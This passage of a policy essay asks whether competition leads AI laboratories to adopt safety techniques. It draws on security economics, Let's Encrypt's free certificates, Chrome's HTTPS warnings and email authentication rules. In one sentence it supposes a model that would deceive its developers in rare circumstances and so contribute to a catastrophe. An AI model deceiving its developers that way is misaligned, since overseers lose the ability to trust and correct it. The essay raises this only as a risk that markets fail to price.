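This is the strongest case for the race to the top, but it applies less well to frontier laboratories. They resemble Tsoy's model provider, which may invest too little because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

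Consumers may also reward a company's public stance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But downloads after a news story are weak evidence of steady demand for alignment, and The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just loosened its pledge to delay dangerous development.

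### Uneven adoption

Even if competition makes developers safer on average, some may not be safe enough. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe, the least careful one matters more than the average. Customers can put pressure on a company that falls short, but they cannot stop it from operating. Rivals can also be slow to follow. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

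Some critics argue that safety research can increase the danger if adopting its results is optional. In their view, cautious laboratories adopt new safeguards, which slow them down, and reckless ones pull ahead. The reckless laboratories then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research, until the leading laboratory is one of the least careful.

This argument depends on how much a safeguard reduces the adopter's chance of winning. In a simple example, a cautious laboratory and a reckless one are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner's safety matters. The risk of disaster is 10% if the cautious laboratory wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 25%. A new safeguard then halves the cautious laboratory's risk to 5% but slows the laboratory down. If its chance of winning drops to 30%, the overall risk rises to 29.5%. If its chance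 drops only to 45%, the overall risk falls to about 24%. The safeguard reduces the overall risk as long as the cautious laboratory keeps at least a 43% chance of winning.

The argument is therefore strongest against slow, expensive safeguards and very weak against those that cost almost nothing or make a model more useful. It also depends on the reckless laboratory never adopting the safeguard, but further research might make the safeguard cheap enough for that laboratory to adopt.

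Another objection is that AI development isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because some developers don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. In the two-firm example, such a firm might value the harm that each adoption prevents at 1 instead of 5. At a cost of 4, it would refuse even a binding agreement, since it would pay 4 to gain 2. Helping firms coordinate would not be enough. Someone would have to compel the unwilling firm, pay it, or make the technique much cheaper.

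### What buyers can see, and who suffers

Whether safety wins or loses sales depends largely on the buyer. Buyers have good reason to pay for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer and would suffer from a failure themselves. For security products, one or both of these conditions have often not been met.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* explains the visibility problem with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In the example, 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will pay $2,000. At that price nobody offers a good car, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. A vendor that spends more on security is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because buyers won't pay for a difference they can't check.

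The vendors may not know how secure their products are either. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes this objection to Anderson's account and calls the result a "market for silver bullets". It cites research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered, but accepts that this does not settle which account is right. The objection seems important for AI because a laboratory may know more about a model than its customers do and still be unable to predict how it will behave in untested situations. If so, openness is not enough without better tests. Anderson and Moore make the same point about security, where risks cannot be managed better until they are measured better.

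Independent evaluations can help buyers, but it matters who pays for them. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computer systems, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. A later European scheme had vendors pay, which gave them an incentive to seek the most lenient evaluator. The international Common Criteria kept this arrangement, and Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. AI laboratories that choose and pay their own auditors would have the same incentive.

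Making flaws public seems to get vendors to fix them sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a fix at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

The evidence on competition itself is more mixed, and more competitors do not reliably mean faster fixes. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a vendor took to fix a flaw depended partly on its rivals with the same flaw and on vendors in other markets that shared it. But *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), which studied web browsers from 2009 to 2018, found that vendors could respond faster in a more concentrated market, although the effect weakened when one vendor became too dominant.

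Buyers may also understand a danger but not pay to prevent it, because the harm falls on someone else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

Alignment failures vary in how easily customers notice them and how much of the harm customers bear. A business will probably notice if a coding model keeps ignoring its instructions, and it can switch to a competitor. It is much less likely to notice that a model would deceive its developers in rare circumstances. If that deception contributed to a catastrophe, the business would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Competition should therefore encourage laboratories to fix everyday unreliability, but it gives them little reason to protect the public from rare disasters.

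Liability can shift the harm back to whoever can prevent it. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Liability would be weaker against an AI catastrophe, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

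## Cutting the cost: free certificates for websites

One way to get a technique adopted is to make it so cheap that hardly anyone has a reason to refuse it. The best-documented attempt began in late 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, started giving away the certificates that websites need for HTTPS and automated getting and renewing them.

HTTPS suited this approach because its benefit to a site didn't depend on how many other sites used it. The main browsers already supported it, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately. Each owner only had to weigh that benefit against the cost, which was high for a small site.

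### What HTTPS used to cost

In 2015 the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name and $766 for a "wildcard" certificate, which also covers subdomains (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). Their prices for a single name ranged from $69 to $399, although browsers treated these basic certificates identically. Smaller sellers could be much cheaper. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale et al., 2016) puts the full range at $5 to $1,000 a year.

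The owner also had to do a good deal by hand. They generated a secret key, used it to create a "signing request" (a file containing the domain name and the matching public key), sent the file to an authority, proved they controlled the domain, paid, and waited, sometimes for days. They then installed the certificate on the server, along with the extra certificates that link it to the authority. The certificate expired after a year or so, and the owner had to repeat the process.

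Mistakes could leave a site worse off than before, because browsers warn visitors away from a site whose certificate is faulty or expired. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Zakir Durumeric and others, which found that owners had correctly configured only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers. About 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site, and owners let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

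### Where skilled people failed

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, watched people go through the manual process. They gave university students a security quiz and invited the 30 highest scorers to two-hour sessions in December 2015. Of the 28 who took part, 17 had worked as system administrators and had set up this kind of encryption before.

Each participant played an administrator at a small or medium-sized company who had to set up HTTPS on Apache, the most common web server software, and make it secure enough to pass an audit. They could search the web freely, and they talked through their work while a researcher took notes.

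Four of the 28 had no valid setup when time ran out, and none of those four had done the job before. Of the other 24, two-thirds earned a B on a widely used grading scale and six earned an A or A-minus.

Four participants failed the task, and many of the errors came early. Nineteen participants had to create their signing request more than once, most often because they had entered the wrong domain name. Six created a self-signed certificate, which no browser would trust, and tried to upload it to the authority instead of a signing request. Only five installed the full set of linking certificates. All but six found Apache's configuration files confusing. Participants visited 60 websites on average, often switching tutorials when the instructions did not fit their server.

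The real process was harder in some ways than the one in the study. Krombholz and colleagues built a simple stand-in for the certification authority, so participants didn't have to choose a seller or pay. Their results are therefore evidence about labour but not about price.

### How Let's Encrypt replaced the manual steps

Let's Encrypt communicates with websites through a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment). A program on the web server handles the owner's side, and the exchange goes as follows:

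1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the authority. This serves as an account.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, the authority sends back a random string of characters and a list of acceptable ways to prove control of the name.
4. The program usually puts the string in a file at a set address on the website and reports that the file is ready. The authority then fetches the file, which only someone in control of the site should be able to put there.
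5. Once every name has passed, the program sends a signing request and the authority issues the certificate.

The program can also put the string in the domain's DNS records, which Let's Encrypt requires for wildcard certificates. It renews a certificate by placing a new order before the old one expires. Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate by hand or make an exception.

An attacker who diverts internet traffic, for example with a false routing announcement, can intercept the authority's request and pass the check for someone else's site. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checking each site from several networks at once.

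Let's Encrypt also made its certificates valid for only 90 days, when other authorities offered a year or more. Few people want to renew by hand every quarter, so the short lifetime pushed website owners to automate renewal. According to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), all publicly trusted authorities will have to limit certificates to 47 days by 2029.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, released a program now called Certbot to go with the service. Certbot gets the certificate, edits the server's configuration files, tests the result, and undoes its changes if the test fails.

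### Who paid

Let's Encrypt belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit that had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018. In January 2019, valid Let's Encrypt certificates covered 155 million names, so each name cost roughly two cents a year, not counting services that companies donated.

The first money came in late 2014 from the EFF, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the network equipment maker Cisco, and Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. By 2018 corporate sponsors supplied 83% of the funding, grants and large gifts 14%, and individuals 3%.

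Mozilla and the EFF wanted the whole web encrypted, and people at both were already working on automated certificate authorities. The other companies' reasons are less clear. They all do business on the web and the cost was small for them, so improving it may have been worth the money even though competitors benefited too. ISRG's founders chose a non-profit because they thought its governance rules would keep the service stable and trustworthy. Non-profit status probably also reassured companies that they weren't helping to build a rival.

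A drawback of the model, according to ISRG (2025), is that people may forget to fund a service they never have to think about.

Besides funding, Let's Encrypt needed browsers to trust it. It can take years for most devices to accept a new authority, and ISRG estimated that buying an already trusted one would cost between $1 million and $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt by signing its certificate, and nearly all browsers accepted the free certificates from the start.

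DANE, a free alternative, lets site owners publish their own certificate details in DNS records signed with DNSSEC. It was published in 2012, but by 2019 no major browser supported it and almost no web servers used it. A site with DANE still needed an ordinary certificate for its visitors' browsers, so DANE saved the owner nothing. Cutting the cost of a technique achieves little if adopters must also wait for others, in this case browser makers, to support it.

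### How much HTTPS grew

Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. According to ISRG's annual report, the number of websites Let's Encrypt served rose from 492 million to 762 million in the latest year.

The number of certificates issued is a poor measure of security because one site receives several a year and may not use them. The share of page loads that use HTTPS and the share of sites that support it are better measures, but the two can differ widely.

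*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives an example of how counting page loads can mislead. Two people each visit the same nine unencrypted sites from a page of Google search results. One opens every site in a new tab, so Google loads once and 10% of the page loads are encrypted. The other goes back to Google before each new site, so Google loads nine times and the figure is 50%. The encrypted share also depends on whether the count includes moves within a page, as when Facebook swaps in new content without reloading. For American users of Chrome on Windows in early 2017, including these moves raised the share from 63% to 77%.

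| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (around 2020) | Thompson and colleagues |
| Pages loaded in Firefox, worldwide | Below 30% | About 80% (some five years later) | ISRG |
| Top million sites that offer HTTPS | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Top million sites that use HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
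| Sites in the top million throughout 2015–2019 that offer HTTPS | 56% (2015) | 86% (January 2019) | Calculated from Aas and colleagues |

ISRG has also published a higher starting figure. According to its annual report, 39% of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt began. ISRG's director, Josh Aas, gave eWeek a similar figure of 39.5% for December 2015. The lower figure in the table may come from an earlier date. The annual report compares its 39% with "over 95%" today, but the later figure covers only "many parts of the world", so the difference overstates the global rise.

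HTTPS protected a larger share of page loads than of sites because people spend most of their time on a few popular sites, which adopted it early. In February 2017, 87% of the top 100 sites offered HTTPS, compared with 40% of the top million. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues note in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that most page visits were protected because a minority of sites had adopted HTTPS.

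In early 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates covered 58% of the domain names that answered over HTTPS, but they protected under 4% of the secure connections made by people using test versions of Firefox. Free certificates can therefore explain much of the growth in HTTPS among small sites, but they directly account for little of the rise in page loads over HTTPS. That rise also had other causes, including browser warnings.

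### One decision, millions of sites

Most small sites run on a hosting company's servers, and the company controls how HTTPS works on them. Before Let's Encrypt, many of these companies expected customers to buy a certificate elsewhere and upload it, or offered no HTTPS at all, which could leave even a very determined customer without it.

In December 2014, a year before Let's Encrypt launched publicly, the people building it already had integration with every hosting platform as a goal (Schoen, 2014). By 2019 around 200 hosting providers had built in Let's Encrypt, and many of their customers got HTTPS without doing anything.

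Aas and colleagues examined which programs requested certificates in December 2018 and January 2019. Certbot, a tool for people who run their own servers, accounted for half of the internet addresses making requests but 11% of the domain names covered. A plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies often use, accounted for 3% of the addresses and 49% of the names. Squarespace, which hosts websites that customers build themselves, covered 5.2 million names from fewer than 50 addresses.

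*How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) found that hosting companies already drove 68% of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year. Three companies that certified their customers' domains in bulk covered 47%.

Some of this concentration reflects how few companies host the web. Customers of Amazon or the French host OVH, for example, often chose Let's Encrypt themselves. Still, the few largest providers that automatically issued certificates to all their customers accounted for 34% of Let's Encrypt names in 2019.

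Site owners who had to act for themselves made less use of the free certificates. Manousis and colleagues checked domains that had obtained Let's Encrypt certificates in the service's first months and found that only about half were using them on the standard HTTPS port. Some owners seem to have requested a certificate out of curiosity.

Free certificates were essential for the hosts. At $69 each, the lowest of the five list prices, certificates for Squarespace's sites would have cost over $300 million a year before any bulk discount. But a host could also have reasons not to offer free certificates. Aertsen points out that some might prefer to keep HTTPS as a feature of their more expensive packages. GoDaddy, a large host, sold certificates itself, and of the 1.6 million HTTPS names running on its own server software in January 2019, only nine used Let's Encrypt.

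### Money, labour and the risk of breakage

Let's Encrypt simultaneously reduced the price, the work and the risk of breaking a site, so we cannot tell from its growth which reduction mattered most.

The evidence on the effect of price is indirect. StartCom, a certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but had not automated the whole process. Four years later, most page loads were still unencrypted. This suggests that making certificates free was not enough, though StartCom's offer had catches, including a fee for cancelling a certificate. The biggest sites seem to have cared little about price. In 2019, more than 83% of the top 100 used certificates that involve checks on the organisation behind the site, a type Let's Encrypt does not offer. The five large authorities still charged at least as much as they had in 2015.

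The evidence on labour is much better. *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 31 computer science students tried to set up HTTPS both manually and with Certbot, with half starting on each method. Twenty-eight succeeded with Certbot. Only 16 succeeded manually, and all of them also succeeded with Certbot, taking a median of 65 minutes by hand and 18 with Certbot. Two smaller experiments by Matthew Bernhard and others, with 19 participants in total, gave conflicting results on which method was easier.

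Most of the manual failures involved Apache and file permissions and had little to do with cryptography. An alignment method with free code and a clear theory could run into the same problem if it is awkward to fit into a laboratory's existing training systems.

Automation also seems to have lowered the risk of breakage. Among the top million sites, 2.2% of those with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones in 2019, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites. The two groups differ in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

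Automation also brought new ways to fail. Certbot's instructions did not mention that a site may need a certificate for its address both with and without "www". Three of the 16 students who completed both tasks got a Certbot certificate that did not match their site, a mistake none of them made by hand. An error at the authority can also affect many sites at once. In January 2022 Let's Encrypt had to cancel about two million certificates because of a fault in its checks. It later helped create a standard that lets an authority tell websites to renew early.

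Some fears of breakage were unrelated to certificates. Seven security auditors told Krombholz and colleagues that companies mainly worried about shutting out people with old browsers, and three of the auditors mentioned overloaded help lines. The auditors thought this was often just an excuse.

### Where certificates are still hard to get

Even with Let's Encrypt, getting a certificate that browsers trust is still complicated for some devices. A home router or office printer often has an address such as 192.168.0.1, which millions of other networks also use. Nobody owns that address, so no certificate authority can check who controls it.

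Encryption lags on private sites, such as local devices and company intranets, as the cost argument would predict. Thompson and colleagues report that these sites are by far the largest source of unencrypted page loads in Chrome. On Linux, 84% of page loads used HTTPS in 2025, but excluding private sites raises the figure to nearly 97%. On Windows, it rises from 95% to 98%.

The problem has also kept some public websites on HTTP. Some manufacturers run web pages that set up a device by sending commands to it over the user's own network. Browsers normally block encrypted pages from sending unencrypted requests, so manufacturers left these pages unencrypted too. Chrome recently added a permission that lets users allow such requests.

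Besides the difference in cost, encrypting a private site brings less benefit than encrypting a public one, because an attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit the lack of encryption.

Some manufacturers get around the obstacle by giving each device its own public name. The German company AVM does this for its Fritz!Box routers, which then get Let's Encrypt certificates automatically. By 2019, AVM's domain had 237,000 names under it and that of Keenetic, another device maker, had 875,000, and over 99% of the names under such manufacturers' domains used Let's Encrypt. These devices faced the same danger on the local network as any others, but their owners no longer had to get certificates themselves.

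## Conditions set by firms that control access

Even after certificates became cheap and automatic, many website owners had no strong reason to adopt HTTPS. It mostly protects visitors, who rarely notice whether a page is encrypted. A gatekeeper, a firm that controls access to users or traffic, can give owners a reason by penalising those who don't adopt it.

In the two-firm example, adopting cost 6 and saved the adopter 5, so neither firm adopted. Suppose a gatekeeper now takes business worth 2 away from any firm that hasn't adopted. A firm then loses 1 by adopting and 2 by not adopting, whatever its rival does, so both adopt. The penalty only has to exceed the net cost of adopting, which is 1 here. If a lone adopter also lost sales worth 2 to its rival, the penalty would have to exceed 3.

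Google has been able to impose such penalties on websites because it runs both the most popular search engine and the most popular browser.

### Chrome's sequence

In August 2014, Google Search began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher. According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the signal affected fewer than 1% of searches and carried less weight than good content, though the company said it might strengthen it later.

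The Chrome team also began to reserve features for HTTPS pages. *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features*, a proposal from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, applied this restriction to new features that handle personal information, passwords or payment details. Chrome then withdrew some existing features from HTTP pages. In November 2015, Weinberger (2015) announced in *Intent to Remove* that HTTP pages would lose access to the user's location. By late 2016, a site also needed HTTPS to work offline or send notifications, and Google was presenting such features to site owners as a business reason to switch. The team restricted HTTP instead of dropping it because millions of sites still offered only HTTP, according to Chromium's *Deprecating Powerful Features on Insecure Origins*.

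Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* next proposed labeling HTTP pages explicitly, because people tend not to notice a missing padlock. It pointed out that browsers warned people about faulty encryption but not about pages with no encryption at all.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Chrome shows "Not secure" on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card details |
| October 2017 | The label also appears when users type anything into an HTTP page, and on all HTTP pages in Incognito mode |
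| July 2018 | The label appears on all HTTP pages |
| September 2018 | Chrome drops the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages |
| October 2018 | The label turns red when users enter data on an HTTP page |
| 2022 | Users can choose a setting that asks permission before loading an HTTP site |
| Earlier in 2026 | Chrome turns this setting on for users of its Enhanced Protection mode, who number over a billion |
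| October 2026 | Chrome turns it on for everyone, for public sites only |

The permission request deals with a weakness of the labels. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a label appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have seen or changed the traffic. It never appears if an HTTP address immediately forwards the user to an HTTPS one. Chrome now tries HTTPS first and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Once the user agrees, Chrome doesn't ask about that site again unless they stay away for at least two weeks, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026).

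Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Thompson and colleagues report that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them, but they had not paid attention to it. Many used HTTP only for forwarding, where no label had ever appeared, so they had faced no visible penalty that might have prompted them to switch.

### Why each step waited

Emily Schechter (2016), in *Moving towards a more secure web*, supported introducing the labels gradually, partly because people stop noticing warnings they see too often. (She worked on Chrome and is not the Schechter who co-wrote the threshold model.) Just over half of page loads in desktop Chrome used HTTPS at the time, so labelling every HTTP page would have put a warning on nearly half of page loads. Chrome started with HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card details, because the danger was greatest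 there and fewer pages were affected.

Chromium's original proposal had suggested tying each step to the share of browsing that was already secure. As a starting point for discussion, browsers might mark HTTP pages as "dubious" once that share passed 65% and as "non-secure" once it passed 75%, then stop marking HTTPS pages once it passed 85%. The actual timing was fairly close. When the label reached all HTTP pages in July 2018, 76% of Chrome traffic on Android and 85% on ChromeOS used HTTPS, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, acknowledged that too many pages had used HTTP for Chrome to show a strong red warning on all of them earlier.

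A permission request interrupts people much more than a label does, so Google could not introduce one until HTTP was rare. Google tested the request on a small share of users in 2025. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. After the full release in October 2026, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and under 1% saw three or more. The exemption for private sites, such as home routers and company intranets, helped keep these numbers low.

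The gatekeeper therefore also needs enough sites to adopt a protocol before it can harshly penalize the rest with little risk to itself. Early on, a harsh penalty would annoy most of its users and might send some of them to another browser. Milder measures can raise adoption until harsher ones become practical. Google could change its search ranking and restrict new features while HTTPS was still uncommon because neither measure interrupted anyone's browsing.

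### What made HTTPS grow

Google's pressure coincided with several other events. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance began in June 2013. In 2015 engineers published HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol that the main browsers support only over encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt opened to the public at the end of that year, and the first "Not secure" labels followed in January 2017.

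HTTPS use was already growing before most of this. Felt and colleagues cite a study by Durumeric and others, which found that the number of the million most popular sites serving certificates rose 23% between 2012 and 2013. Felt and colleagues also looked at traffic on a network link in Japan, where the HTTPS share of web traffic rose from around 20% in January 2014 to around 40% in January 2017. The labels can't have caused that growth, except where site owners adopted HTTPS early because they expected the labels.

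Free certificates were probably not the main reason large sites adopted HTTPS either, since those sites cared little about price. Felt and colleagues credit public demand for HTTPS and new features that required it. They report that many large sites switched after the public learned of surveillance and tampering, such as internet providers inserting their own advertisements into other people's pages.

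Some evidence suggests that the labels sped up the switch to HTTPS. Google tracked 100 popular sites that it didn't own. In February 2016, 24 of them used HTTPS by default. A year later, just after the first labels appeared, 44 did, and by July 2018 the number was 83. Among sites that hadn't yet switched, about 2.5% a month did so in the first period (20 of 76) and about 7% a month in the second (39 of 56). But features, speed and public expectations also encouraged sites to switch, and some sites may have spent years preparing a switch that they finished in 2017 or 2018.

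The most direct evidence comes from the pages that Chrome labelled first. Schechter (2017), in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security*, reported that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% in about three months. The overall HTTP share of desktop browsing probably took all of 2016 to fall by a similar proportion, a fifth or a quarter, since the HTTPS share rose by just over ten percentage points that year.

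Still, Google gave no figure for similar pages without a label. Some owners may have moved only their login form to HTTPS, which would count as a success on this measure but leave the rest of the site exposed. Firefox introduced warnings for these pages at about the same time, so the result can't be attributed to Chrome alone.

The evidence that free certificates increased HTTPS adoption is stronger for small sites. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among the top million sites up to February 2017, when the labels had barely started, to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added HTTPS. Mirian and colleagues studied the top million sites in August 2017 and found that, outside the 10,000 most popular, HTTPS use correlated with the choice of hosting provider and the cost of certificates. A site's age was almost unrelated to whether it used HTTPS.

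Speed is the hardest explanation to test. HTTP/2 and Let's Encrypt arrived within months of each other, so researchers can't separate their effects by date, and scanning a site for HTTPS doesn't show why the owner installed it.

None of these causes explains why HTTPS use differed between countries. In early February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Site owners in all three countries could get free certificates and faced the same browser policies. Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap, and wondered whether culture, older technical systems or local law was responsible.

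Most likely, different causes mattered for different sites, and some of those causes depended on each other. Without free certificates, a warning on every HTTP page would have penalized many small site owners who had no cheap way to comply. When people objected that certificates were expensive, Chromium pointed them to Let's Encrypt. HTTPS use in Chrome still levelled off around 2020, short of full adoption, even though certificates were free and every HTTP page carried a warning.

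### Public logs for certificates

Browser makers also have power over the authorities that issue certificates. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless or hacked authority can put every website at risk. Certificate Transparency makes wrongly issued certificates visible. *Mission Accomplished?* (2017), a study of web security features, lists it among the measures that followed break-ins at certificate authorities.

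An authority sends each new certificate to searchable public logs whose entries cannot be deleted. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the authority usually includes in the certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks for these receipts. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

Certificate authorities would have had little reason to log their certificates if browsers hadn't required it. An authority that did so voluntarily would have exposed its own mistakes to the public, while an attacker could still have obtained an unlogged certificate from another authority. The logs protect people only if browsers reject certificates that aren't in them.

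In 2015, Chrome began to require logging for "extended validation" certificates, an expensive type with more checks on the buyer. It then applied the rule to every certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome shows a full-page warning if a newer certificate has no receipts, so an authority can hardly sell a certificate without them for a public website. Existing certificates remained valid until they expired, so the change didn't suddenly break working sites, and most site owners never had to do anything.

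Certificate authorities were a much easier target than the web as a whole, because there were far fewer of them than websites and they all depended on browsers for their business. Frontier laboratories are similarly few, but no single firm controls their access to customers the way Chrome controls a certificate authority's.

### The card companies' narrower rule

Visa and Mastercard's early HTTPS rule for online merchants didn't spread to the rest of the web. The card companies could threaten to stop a shop from taking card payments, but they had no similar power over a newspaper or a blog. Even for shops, the rule mainly concerned card details. Android Authority reports that some sites secured only the page where customers entered their card number, and that a site could quite easily set up encryption for the compliance check and remove it afterwards.

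The rule would probably not have spread by itself even if it had covered many more sites, because encrypting a shop's site protects that shop's customers but does not make encryption more valuable to a blog. This explanation seems more convincing than Ozment and Schechter's, which treats the rule as a partial mandate that covered too few sites to reach the threshold. When a technique has no network effect, a gatekeeper's rule reaches about as far as the gatekeeper's power. Chrome's labels reached further because they applied to any page that a Chrome user opened.

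### Email rules and the minimum they set

Email authentication has a network effect, and a few very large mail providers can require senders to use it. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

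Kumaran's post also announced the stricter rules for bulk senders, with Yahoo's support. From February 2024 these senders needed SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. They also had to let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%.

According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender if it reaches about 5,000 messages in a day even once. A sender can't split its mail between subdomains to stay under the limit. When mail bounces, the sender receives an error code identifying what to fix. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke the rules.

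Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Large senders to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses must pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains how senders whose mail has bounced can comply, and its sample DMARC record has a policy of "none".

Authentication increased sharply. Valimail, which sells email security, reported Google's October 2024 figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion that year, and 50% more bulk senders were following best practices. If the 65% drop came on top of the earlier 75% and Google measured both in the same way, unauthenticated mail had fallen to about 9% of its original level.

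DMARC records spread too, but mostly in their weakest form. Länge and colleagues cite studies that found DMARC on under 5% of domains before 2019 and on about half of the million most popular domains in 2025. Berezin sees a clear jump in the number of records when the 2024 rules came in, but no matching rise in enforcement.

In January 2025 Dark Reading reported that, by Valimail's count, the share of DMARC users who enforce had dropped from 18% to under 14% in a year. This share can fall even if nobody weakens their policy. If 18 of 100 domains enforce and another 30 then join with a policy of "none", it falls to just under 14%. The 2024 rules brought in many new adopters who did only what the rules demanded. Valimail's technology chief said most were afraid of blocking legitimate messages.

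More popular domains adopt and enforce DMARC more often. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports that Palisade's scan of roughly the top 100,000 domains found DMARC on 58.1% of them. About 37% of all the domains enforced it. The rules may not explain the higher rates, because large organisations also have more staff to fix their mail systems and more to lose from forgery.

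The US government set a stricter requirement than Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, which accepted the first step towards a DMARC policy of "reject". In 2017 it told its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares countries' rules on email security, reports that adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months. This shows that a stricter requirement can raise adoption, although the comparison with private senders is not entirely fair because the agencies belong to the government that gave the order.

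A large customer that required AI laboratories to run a safety test, but didn't say what result was acceptable, would make the same mistake.

### Private regulation

One could object that adoption in all of these examples was not really voluntary. Bulk senders have little choice about following Gmail's rules, and certificate authorities even less about following Chrome's. On this view, Google regulates parts of the internet, and its success doesn't show whether competitors adopt safety techniques voluntarily.

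The objection is largely right that firms adopted these techniques under pressure. The cases show that adoption can spread without legislation if a private firm has enough power and chooses to use it, not that firms adopt safety techniques once someone explains the benefits. Google gave bulk senders four months' notice of its requirements. The cases still matter for AI, because a large customer or supplier might impose a condition years before a legislature could agree on one.

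Some of these conditions also leave more choice than others. Chrome still loads HTTP sites, and users can turn off the permission request, so a site owner who ignores the warnings loses only some visitors. Bulk senders have less choice, because they can't reach readers when their mail bounces.

Private rules raise some of the same worries as government regulation, but have fewer safeguards. The firm that writes them may make them too strict or too lax, and the people they burden have little say. A writer for MarTech, a marketing trade site, argued that the bulk-sender rules would hurt legitimate marketers while spammers carried on. The writer noted that anyone could pay $600 a month for a service that sends two million emails from constantly changing addresses. The large fall in unauthenticated mail suggests that the rules achieved something, but it doesn't disprove the writer's claim about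 spammers, who can authenticate their mail too.

Google consulted others before using its power, but it kept the decision for itself. The Chrome team posted its labeling plan to public mailing lists and asked other browser makers, developers and users to comment. The email rules rely on open standards that any provider can check.

### Why a gatekeeper uses its power

A gatekeeper that imposes a condition may lose some customers to rivals that don't. Warnings irritate users, and a mail provider that rejects badly configured mail will sometimes block messages its customers wanted.

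A gatekeeper accepts these drawbacks when it gets enough of the benefit. The owner of one small website gains little from encrypting it, but Google earns money from people's use of the whole web, so it benefits slightly from every site that becomes safer. HTTPS also serves Google's interests more directly, by making its cookies much harder to exploit and its advertisements much harder to alter. The Chromium project's case for labelling HTTP pages linked to reports of American intelligence agents using Google's cookies to find targets for hacking. It also linked to a discussion of internet providers replacing the code that identifies who gets paid for a Google advertisement.

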